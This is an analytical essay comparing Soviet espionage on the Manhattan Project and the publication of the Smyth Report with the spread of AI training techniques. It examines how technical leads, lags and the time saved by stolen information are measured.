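# Nuclear and military secrecy as a precedent for how fast AI techniques spread

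## What a technical lead consists of and how a lag is measured

A technical lead is the advantage a state or company holds while it can build something that its rivals cannot. Governments have long used secrecy to protect their leads in weapons, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now keep many of their training methods secret too. Leads have lasted very different lengths of time. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. Some military aircraft have gone unmatched for decades. Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* contrasts Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*, with present-day China, which struggles to match American jet fighters. In AI, rivals usually match a leading result within months. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond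 the binary*, that holds even for models that anyone can download.

A technical lead can consist of more than a secret, so better secrecy may not explain why some leads last longer than others. In 1945 many Americans thought the country's lead in atomic weapons was a secret it could keep. When reporters pressed President Harry Truman that October on whether the United States would share the atomic secret, he answered that scientists everywhere already had the science and that only the know-how was secret. He added that other countries could not use even the know-how, because they lacked the industrial plant (transcript, Truman Library, 1945).

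A board of consultants to the State Department made a similar distinction a few months later in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The board thought the American monopoly rested on physical facilities and on knowledge ranging from pure theory to practical know-how. It recalled that many people had at first believed instead that the bomb involved "a few simple, static secrets".

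A finer division is more useful for comparing bombs, aircraft and AI. A lead can rest on five things: the knowledge that the achievement is possible, the general idea of how it works, the detailed design, the tacit skill of people who have done it before, and the materials and the industry to process them.

### What a fission bomb needs

A fission bomb needs fissile material and a way to assemble it. Fissile material consists of atoms whose nuclei split when a neutron hits them, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough material is packed closely together, this chain reaction grows by itself. The bomb must therefore keep the material from sustaining the reaction until detonation, then pack it together very quickly. The Hiroshima bomb used a gun-type design, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The Nagasaki bomb used implosion, in which a shell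 of ordinary explosive squeezes a plutonium core until it is dense enough to sustain the reaction.

The most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon is producing the enriched uranium or plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts whose findings appeared in Nuclear Monitor (2008). Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb requires, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. The two differ slightly in mass and hardly at all in chemistry, so separating them takes enormous plants. Plutonium does not occur in nature in useful amounts, so a state has to make it in nuclear reactors and then extract it chemically.

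By the end of 1945, the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, had spent about $1.19 billion at Oak Ridge, where it enriched uranium, and $390 million at Hanford, where it made plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $74 million for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. The two production sites together cost about 21 times as much as the laboratory.

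### The five parts of a lead

Before 1945 nobody knew for certain that a bomb would work, and the doubt held governments back. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Michael Aaron Dennis, recounts how Vannevar Bush, who organised American wartime research, set up three scientific committees to study the question. Bush went back to President Roosevelt for approval of a full-scale effort only after the last committee had judged a weapon feasible within a reasonable time. A country that starts after Hiroshima doesn't have to settle whether a bomb can work. Thorfin Hogness, a chemist who had worked on the project in Chicago, wrote in the University of Chicago Magazine in late 1945 that the greatest atomic secret, that the bomb works, was already out. Some project scientists had proposed never using the bomb, hoping that other countries would think the project had failed.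 One objection was that the government had to account for the two billion dollars it had spent.

The general idea of the atomic bomb was hardly a secret. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Chicago scientists warned in the Franck Report that the fundamental facts of nuclear power were common knowledge. That August, the US government published an official history that explained the gun principle but left out implosion.

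Most of the work at Los Alamos went into turning the idea of the bomb into a detailed design. In *Knowing Machines*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi describe five lectures that the physicist Robert Serber gave to the laboratory's first recruits in April 1943, which already contained an essentially complete idea of the bomb. The original plan for the laboratory had allowed for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from practical matters that had looked simple in advance. For example, the designers had meant to use a gun for plutonium as well as for uranium, but they gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944 after finding that plutonium from reactors would start the chain reaction too early. A rival with the right drawings would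 not spend time on a plutonium gun.

Theory, drawings and plant specifications are explicit knowledge, which people can write down, store and copy without personal contact. A spy can photograph it. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people learn by practice and find hard or impossible to write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle, which parents teach by showing rather than by handing over a list of instructions. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors, who saw a military advantage in tacit knowledge because "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

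The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had everything they needed to make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but whose machines kept going out of balance and breaking up. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. Wearing fabric gloves solved the problem. Carrigan presents this as a case of tacit knowledge, and it is one in the sense that nobody had told the Iranians. But the rule fits in a single sentence, and once somebody has written it down it is as easy to copy as a drawing. Much of what is called tacit knowledge is probably like this, and a determined rival can recover it through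 a few weeks of trial and error. Judgment built up over years of practice is harder to copy.

Materials and industry differ from the other parts of a technical lead because knowledge cannot replace them. A rival with a complete set of weapon drawings must still find uranium ore, build the plants, train people to run them and wait for enough material to accumulate. Each step takes time that espionage cannot eliminate.

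### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A developer needs chips, data, training techniques and engineers to build one. A technique here means a method for building or training a system, not the finished system or the materials it needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of assembling the resources for a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

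An AI model is a neural network, a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and software adjusts the connections slightly whenever the network makes mistakes. This stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and by rewarding good answers, which takes fewer chips but a great deal of skilled labour. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them.

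Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights, which are the strengths of all its connections. A developer can store and copy them as a file. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file and anyone can download it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file and lets customers use the model only through its own service.

Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it again almost for free, though running it still takes chips. A stolen bomb can't be duplicated this way. The weights do not include the training recipe, however. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use and modify it without learning what data the developer chose or what the developer tried and abandoned.

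The five parts of a lead carry over to AI fairly well. When a company releases a model that can do something new, every competitor learns that it is possible. The general idea might be that rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems teaches it to reason at length. The detailed design is the exact mixture of data, settings and stages. The tacit skill includes engineers' sense of which experiments are worth running. Chips and data centres take the place of uranium and enrichment plants. Training data fits less neatly because it is a raw material that developers can copy like a document.

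*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the value of spying depends on which of these parts the leader has and the rival lacks. If the leading project is ahead because of a few abstract ideas, a spy can steal them easily and the theft is worth a lot. If it is ahead because it can afford to train much larger networks by methods that everyone already knows, stealing ideas about algorithms changes little. Spies might still help with the engineering, because even scaling up known methods takes a great deal of adjustment to get them working.

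### Lag and time saved

The lag is the time between the leader first achieving a result and a given rival matching it. The time saved is how much later the rival would have succeeded without the stolen or leaked information. People easily confuse the two, but they can differ greatly, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose that country A tests a new weapon in 2000. Country B steals part of the design in 2001 and tests its own weapon in 2004. Had the theft failed, B's scientists would have worked out the missing details themselves and tested in 2005. The lag is four years and the theft saved B one year, so perfect secrecy would have extended A's lead to five years. B would have built the weapon without its spies, but the year they saved may matter a great deal, even though the lag was long.

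The lag is calculated from two dates. The time a rival saves by obtaining information has to be estimated, because it depends on when the rival would have succeeded without it. To make that estimate, historians need to know what the rival already had and what was holding it up. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* does not give a reliable figure because its consultants did not know the plans of any rival programme. It does say that theoretical information would help a rival rule out approaches that do not work, settle design features that depend on theory, and carry out several steps in parallel.

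Such help may not bring the final date forward. Hogness thought the United States could give away all its basic science on fission and conceivably not advance another country's bomb by a single day, because industry and technical expertise would be the bottleneck. The time saved can also depend on who receives the information. Acheson's committee, in its letter introducing the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, expected that an early disclosure might help a well-equipped country in a hurry but would make no appreciable difference to a slow programme.

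The length of a lag also depends on whether the rival is trying to build the same thing. American leaders believed during the war that they were racing Germany, but as Dennis notes, the Germans had decided against a comparable project at about the time Roosevelt first approved the American one. Germany's failure to produce a bomb is therefore poor evidence of how well the Americans kept their work secret.

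### Lags in techniques, capabilities and products

A lag also depends on whether the rival has to match the technique, the capability (what the system can do) or a product that customers can use. Suppose an AI developer invents a training technique in January, has a model in March that solves a new class of problems, and sells access to it from September. A competitor trains its own model on the answers from the leader's model, a method called distillation. It reaches the same level in November and releases its model in December. The lag in products is three months and the lag in capability is eight. The lag in the technique continues, because the competitor never learned how the leader did it. That may limit the competitor later, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers cannot use it directly to surpass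 the best existing models.

Weapons programmes also have a gap between a first success and a capability a government can rely on. According to Dennis, the United States could not have produced enough uranium-235 for a second uranium bomb before January 1946. A rival that built one bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would still have lacked a stockpile.

For AI, outsiders can usually see only release dates, and they know little about the models companies use internally. In the invented case, an observer would report a lag of three months when the actual lag was eight, because the leader held its model back for six months and the competitor for only one. The lag in products equals the lag in capability only when both developers wait equally long before release.

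## What Soviet spies obtained and what the Soviet Union still had to build

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. It was a copy of the American implosion design, built from plans that spies inside the Manhattan Project had supplied. The plans were only part of what the Soviet Union needed. Its physicists had been studying chain reactions since before the war, but when the plans reached them in 1945 the country had no means of making plutonium.

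### From physics laboratories to a crash programme

*The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) traces Soviet nuclear physics to institutes that the state founded in the 1920s and early 1930s. The Radium Institute in Leningrad built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles to fire at atomic nuclei. At another Leningrad institute, Abram Ioffe opened a department of nuclear physics in December 1932, and a young physicist, Igor Kurchatov, was running it within about half a year. Some of the people who later built the bomb had also worked abroad. Yuli Khariton, its chief designer, spent 1926 to 1928 at Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge.

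Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich began working out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, describes a paper of theirs that the war kept out of print. They calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They started from an article that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published openly. Peierls used the same article for a secret memorandum he wrote with Otto Frisch in 1940, which led the British government to investigate a bomb. Physicists in Britain and the Soviet Union had therefore both concluded, without spying, that a bomb would take kilograms of material rather than tons.

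The German invasion of June 1941 stopped almost all of this work. That autumn John Cairncross, secretary to the British minister who oversaw atomic research, gave Moscow the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists judged a bomb feasible. Nobody there acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenti Beria, who controlled the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin did not approve a research project until September 1942. Officials showed Kurchatov the stolen report that autumn, and he wrote back that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. He took charge of the project early in 1943.

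The Soviet bomb project stayed small for the rest of the war. Holloway estimates that at most about 1,000 people were working on it in early 1945, and in May Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. By then Soviet intelligence already knew a great deal about the American bomb, so a shortage of information can't explain why the project was so small. Hiroshima changed Stalin's priorities, and two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, he signed a decree creating a special committee to direct the work and an agency to manage the new plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

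Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria later had to tell Stalin that the date would slip. An experimental reactor started up in December 1946. According to doc.surf's *Soviet atomic bomb project*, a plutonium production reactor followed in mid-1948 and the first plutonium metal in mid-1949. The bomb test in August 1949 astonished Americans by coming so soon, though it was about two years later than Kurchatov had first promised.

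### What the spies handed over

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, citing historians of the KGB, reports that spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. That is far more than it would take to convey the idea of a bomb, which Moscow already had from the MAUD report. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic project in 1941. In his 1950 confession, part of which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he recalled that he had at first intended to tell the Soviet authorities only that work on the bomb was going on.

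Fuchs later gave the Soviets the design. He arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with a group of British scientists and helped develop the implosion bomb. He reported that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, the problem that had just forced the Americans to give up on a gun-type plutonium bomb. This was new to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure. He also supplied a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995).

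Two other people at Los Alamos gave away parts of the design. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, volunteered to help Soviet intelligence in the autumn of 1944 and sent his own account of implosion. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, worked on moulds for the explosive charges that squeeze the core, and passed on sketches of that work and a diagram of the bomb. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, suggested that his mechanical details might have filled gaps left by a theorist such as Fuchs.

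Much less is known about Oscar Seborer, an Army electrical technician at Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him from FBI files. The lawyer who had been his go-between claimed that Seborer handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but this looks exaggerated. A 1947 KGB message described a spy group that was evidently his as hardly used. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) notes that he probably knew a good deal about the circuit that fired the detonators but had only a limited view of the whole project.

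The spies also sent information about factories. Before Los Alamos, Fuchs had worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. The Americans had built three enrichment plants, each using a different process, because they could not tell which would work best. Gaseous diffusion turned out to be far better, so a country that knew this could avoid expensive mistakes. Russell McNutt, a civil engineer, supplied plans from the company designing the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The KGB wanted him to move to the site, but he had invested in a summer resort in New York State and refused to go. Hall also reported on ways of separating uranium. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, knew about the reactor at Chalk River and some of the problems engineers had overcome at Hanford, and he wrote Moscow a general report on atomic energy.

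George Koval also had access to Manhattan Project plants, though it is unclear what he sent to the Soviets. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says that Koval was born in America, trained as an engineer in Moscow and returned as an agent of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him and, by luck, assigned him to the project. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then at a site in Ohio. Haynes calls him an active source but does not describe his reports.

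Much of this plant information did not help with the 1949 bomb, because it concerned uranium enrichment and the bomb used plutonium. The Soviet Union did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks that if it had done so earlier, its first bomb would have been the simpler gun type.

A few physical samples also reached Moscow. Greenglass provided part of the bomb's triggering mechanism, and May gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233. The uranium was enough for a laboratory to examine but far too little for a weapon. One sample weighed 162 micrograms, while the first Soviet bomb contained 6.5 kilograms of plutonium, about 40 million times as much material.

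### Why a second copy of the design was valuable

Beria worried throughout that the intelligence was false. *Stalin & the Bomb* quotes a KGB officer who recalled Beria's fear that the enemy was luring the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work "which had no future". He also distrusted his own scientists. When one of them showed him a piece of plutonium and pointed out that it was warm, Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. Immediately after the 1949 test, he drove to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether the two explosions looked alike.

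The scientists had reason to be just as careful. They told one another that Beria had drawn up a list of who would be shot and who would be imprisoned if the test failed. Holloway doubts the list existed but thinks the story shows how they saw their position.

Hall's account of the implosion design was valuable even where it repeated what Fuchs had sent, because their agreement was good evidence that the plans were genuine. The two men used different couriers, so to plant a false design, American counterintelligence would have had to control both of them and keep their stories consistent. Their agreement could not show that the bomb would explode, since both men were describing the same project and would have passed on the same mistakes. The test in New Mexico and the bombing of Nagasaki showed that the design worked.

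### What the Smyth Report gave away

On 11 August 1945, two days after Nagasaki, the US government released its official history of the Manhattan Project. People soon called it the Smyth Report after its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, gives two reasons for publishing it. The scientists who proposed it, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought citizens needed some basic facts to decide what to do about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear boundary for the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on it. They could talk about anything in the book and had to treat the rest as secret. Groves feared that without one the secrets would leak out piece by piece.

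The security rules for the Smyth Report allowed only information that was already known, was fairly obvious or had no real bearing on making bombs. Smyth could therefore write freely about basic physics but had to be brief about chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Wellerstein concludes that the report only appears to explain how to make a bomb.

Groves's critics thought the Smyth Report gave away too much, because a rival would save time by knowing the general outline of the American programme. A reader could learn how large the effort had been and which ways of making fissile material had worked, and could guess from the omissions which had not. Groves thought the outline would come out anyway and that the advanced technical details were what mattered, though he did not expect them to stay secret for ever. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that generals like Groves reasoned that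 a country that had to reinvent all the practical techniques would need more time and money, and might be put off trying.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who considers the critics "more right than wrong". The Soviet programme used the book as a guide to separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers it was recruiting. Soviet translators read it closely. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that the Russian edition included a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from running. American editors had deleted that sentence from the later US edition, which the translators were mainly using. Anyone who compared that edition with the earlier one could see what the Americans regretted publishing.

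Soviet scientists and engineers could discuss the Smyth Report openly, unlike the stolen papers. Kurchatov had to hide the intelligence from nearly all his staff. He presented its contents as his own suggestions in meetings and seminars, and colleagues came to admire his intuition. He could not have trained thousands of engineers that way. Groves's case for publishing the report depended on keeping the omitted details secret, but in 1945 neither he nor his critics knew how many of them had already reached Moscow.

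### What theft could not supply

Khariton began receiving sketches of the American bomb shortly before the July 1945 test. "We had sketches, but we did not have all the calculations," he told Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*. His team repeated the American work and redid all the calculations to make sure the sketches were not disinformation.

The Soviet physicists had been developing their own bomb design and were reluctant to abandon it. After Hiroshima, as relations with the United States worsened, they decided to build the American design, which they knew would work. Peter Kapitsa, one of the country's most eminent physicists, objected. In November 1945 he wrote to Stalin that the American way was long and expensive and that Soviet scientists should find their own. He soon lost his place in the project and the directorship of his institute. The physicists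 later returned to their own design and in 1951 tested a bomb that Khariton described as much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful.

Khariton had a motive for emphasising the scientists' part. He gave the interview partly because he was angry at former KGB officers who claimed that spies were also responsible for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and he had argued in *Soviet scientists speak out* against the idea that Soviet scientists deserve little credit for the atomic bomb. But he called Fuchs a great man and readily admitted that the stolen plans had helped. Wellerstein also finds that the Soviet scientists redid the work independently, and that they had to solve most of the problems of producing fissile material themselves, even though they had some intelligence about it.

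That production took up most of the effort. The type of reactor the Soviet Union built needed large amounts of very pure graphite and uranium metal, and Soviet industry struggled to make either. Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked on uranium for the German wartime project, became a key figure at the plant that produced the uranium metal. He was the only German named a Hero of Socialist Labour after the 1949 test. After engineers got a production reactor running, problems forced them to shut it down. They also had to build a separate chemical plant to extract the plutonium.

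The bomb itself required new facilities too. Even with a sketch of the mould for an explosive charge, somebody still has to cast the charge and check that it burns as intended. In April 1946 Khariton moved to Sarov to set up a weapons laboratory. Sarov was a small town east of Moscow with a disused monastery and a modest armaments factory. Secret police fenced off the area, and the town disappeared from maps.

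By 1951, more than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet programme, according to official figures cited by Holloway. The Soviet Union had started without an assured supply of uranium, and about 200,000 of these people were mining it in Eastern Europe, while over 100,000 were prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants making plutonium and enriched uranium. Prison camps supplied much of the manual labour. These figures date from two years after the first test, so the workforce that produced the first bomb may have been smaller. The CIA's estimate for 1950 was up to 460,000.

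### Why counterintelligence failed

Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail at Los Alamos but caught no spies there. They and the FBI did better elsewhere. FBI agents saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the project's Chicago laboratory, meeting a man they knew was a GRU officer. By bugging a Communist Party organiser's house, they learned that Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, had offered the organiser information. Another Berkeley scientist, Martin Kamen, lost his job after having lunch with a KGB officer posing as a Soviet diplomat. The FBI and Army counterintelligence were both following Kamen, and neither knew about the other until their teams tried to enter the restaurant at the same time.

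In each of these cases, investigators were already watching either the scientist or the contact, so they noticed when the two met. Fuchs and Greenglass reduced this danger by giving their papers to Harry Gold, an inconspicuous American chemist who carried them to Soviet officials. Neither man ever had to be seen with anyone from the Soviet consulate.

Secrecy also limited what the authorities could do with a suspect. The Army called Hiskey up as a reserve officer and sent him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. The historian Harvey Klehr told History.com that officials did not want Hiskey arrested, because charges would have exposed the project.

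Better vetting might have stopped Fuchs, who had been a Communist activist in Germany. British officials vouched for him, and the Americans accepted their word "without further inquiry", as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put it. But the project badly needed talented people and could not be very selective. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also blames the project's leaders for caring more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage.

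Most of the spies were discovered after they had passed on their secrets. May was exposed in late 1945 only because a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected with documents. American and British intelligence identified Fuchs in 1949 by decoding old Soviet cables. British police arrested him in February 1950, five months after the Soviet test, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, as *What's the Context?* (2020) recounts. His capture led the FBI to Gold and then to Greenglass. Loyalty reviews had found Seborer's communist connections by 1949, but no sign of spying. An informant told the FBI about his spying in the mid-1950s, when he was already living in East Germany.

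## How much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb

Most estimates of the time spies saved the Soviet Union fall between one and three years. These estimates are the judgments of well-informed people rather than calculations. The date of the first Soviet test depended on uranium and reactors as well as on the bomb's design, so years saved on the design may have brought the test forward by much less.

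### The estimates

The best-known estimate comes from David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Holloway's view that "the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952" without intelligence about the American one. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so by this estimate espionage saved between 16 and 40 months. Holloway attributed the dates to "the best estimates" and did not show how anyone had reached them. He based his view on the country's strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, its competent engineers, and its own research on chain reactions from 1939 to 1941. These are good reasons to think the Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway, but they don't establish how long it would have taken.

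American officials gave slightly lower figures. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a magazine that Fuchs alone had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a news report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. In April 1951, staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the combined effect of four men at 18 months or more. They reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945.

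That argument assumes that the same information would save both countries the same amount of time. The United States could start building a plant as soon as it knew which kind to build, whereas the Soviet Union in 1945 had no secure supply of uranium for one. The committee's staff were also estimating the progress of the whole Soviet programme, including its ability to fight an atomic war, and not just the date of the first test. One of the four men they discussed, the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950, a year after the test, and the staff admitted that he might not have passed on anything before he left.

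People who worked on the bombs described how espionage helped but did not put a number on the time it saved. Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that intelligence had let his project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", according to Carnegie Quarterly. Victor Weisskopf, a theorist at Los Alamos, told the FBI that Fuchs could have helped Soviet scientists most by telling them which lines of work to ignore. Harold Agnew, a later director of Los Alamos, thought espionage had mainly given the Soviets confidence. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Harold Agnew*, he says their real problem was producing reactors, graphite and uranium in a devastated country.

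Michael Gordin is more sceptical. He argued in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that Soviet scientists put so much work into checking and adapting the stolen data that it's an open question whether they saved any time, though he thought they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that it should be easier to check a design than to come up with one. That is probably right, even though Khariton's team redid all the calculations, because checking one design that works takes less effort than investigating several that might not. The Americans, for example, had spent more than a year on a plutonium gun before abandoning it. But Wellerstein thinks it is very hard to say how much time the intelligence saved, because the Soviet scientists repeated the work.

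### Why the American forecasts do not settle it

The gap between American forecasts and the actual test may be a misleading measure of the time saved. CIA analysts issued their last forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. They gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union beat the probable date by almost four years. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the analysts believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviet Union, so their forecast might seem to show when it would have built a bomb without spies.

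But the forecast was also wrong about things that had nothing to do with spies. The analysts' biggest mistake was about uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and they kept to this view despite good evidence against it. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made between 3 and 5 tons of calcium a year.

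That much calcium could have produced about 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the shipments seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the programme could not be going well because the estimated Soviet ore reserves were too small to support it. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues also blame poor access to Soviet laboratories and a widespread belief that Soviet science was backward for this misjudgement.

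Other Americans made very different forecasts, and each gives a different answer for the time saved:

- General Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. If he was right, espionage saved more than a decade.
- The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that another country would need five years, which would put a Soviet bomb in 1951 and the saving at about two years.
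- Experts cited in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* expected the Soviet Union to take four or five years. The actual interval between the first American and Soviet tests was four years and six weeks, so by this forecast the spies saved less than a year, or nothing.

Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves was right about the obstacles, since the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry slowed the project more than anything else. But Groves did not foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome them. Stalin forced labour and materials into the project while civilians went without, and he took industrial equipment from Eastern Europe. His methods therefore explain some of the gap between the forecasts and the actual date.

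One CIA calculation came close to the date of the first Soviet test, August 1949. In June 1947 the analysts thought the Soviet Union could have at most a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed that the Soviet project would match the American pace from then on, which made January 1950 the earliest date for a bomb. The Soviet reactor had already started in December 1946, six months before the estimate. The Soviet Union took about 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first test, compared with about 31 for the Americans.

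The Soviet project was four years behind the American one when its first reactor started and still four years behind when it tested a bomb. Even with the American design, it went from reactor to bomb no faster than the Americans had. The intelligence may still have helped, since a much poorer country might otherwise have fallen further behind.

### Uranium, reactors and the critical path

A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that sets its finishing date. Nobody can test a plutonium bomb until both the design and the plutonium are ready, so the critical path runs through whichever takes longer. A stolen design therefore brings the test forward only if the country would otherwise have had the plutonium before it had a working design.

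Plutonium production starts with uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. Groves had tried to keep it from getting any. According to Gordin, his Anglo-American Combined Development Trust acquired control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it in the Belgian Congo. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to pass to Soviet control. On Groves's orders, bombers also hit the plant north of Berlin that had made uranium metal for the German project.

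Soviet ore was poor, often only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the best ore under American control was at least half uranium, according to Steury. Soviet miners therefore had to dig up at least 25 times as much ore to get the same amount of uranium.

The attempted monopoly was weak because it covered only known uranium deposits. Before the war the metal had few uses apart from making a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. Once governments did, they found it was fairly common. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany, and Eastern Europe supplied most of the uranium for the early programme. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Soviet Union ultimately got as much as it needed.

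Even so, no bomb design could have shortened the search for uranium. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that this find saved a year in building the experimental reactor. If Kurchatov was right, it saved as much time on the reactor as Fuchs saved on the bomb by Dean's lower estimate.

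The production reactor started up next, in June 1948, according to The New York Review of Books. Holloway recalled that it was shut down for a year, which is hard to reconcile with the first plutonium metal appearing in mid-1949. The bomb was tested that August, so soon after the first plutonium appeared that plutonium was probably the last thing the project was waiting for. If the design had been delaying the test, plutonium would have sat in storage.

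That was with the stolen design, however. To know how much time the theft saved, we would have to know when Soviet scientists would have finished a design without it. The design dates in the following example are invented. The example assumes that plutonium is ready in mid-1949 with or without espionage, and that the test happens as soon as both plutonium and a design are ready.

| | Design ready without theft | Design ready with theft | Test without theft | Test with theft | Time saved |
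| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow design work | mid-1950 | mid-1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1949 | 1 year |
| Fast design work | early 1949 | mid-1948 | mid-1949 | mid-1949 | none |

If the scientists would have been slow to design the bomb on their own, the theft brings the design forward by two years but the test by only one, because the plutonium is not ready until a year after the design. If they would have been fast, the theft does not change the test date.

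The same reasoning shows why Gordin's distinction between time and uncertainty is less sharp than it looks. When a project has to wait for its slowest part, making one part more predictable can bring the expected finishing date forward. Suppose that without the theft the design is equally likely to be ready in mid-1948 or mid-1950, and that with the theft it will certainly be ready in mid-1949. The average design date is the same in both cases. But an early design gains nothing, because there is no plutonium yet, while a late one delays the test by a year, so the theft saves six months on average.

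### Did the spies point the way to plutonium?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on Gordin, argues that espionage also helped the Soviet Union get around its uranium shortage, an effect the example so far has left out. The country's low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. By failing to protect the plutonium bomb's design, the West weakened its attempt to control the raw material. If this is right, the theft may have changed when the Soviet Union had usable fissile material, and could have saved time even if design work was never the bottleneck.

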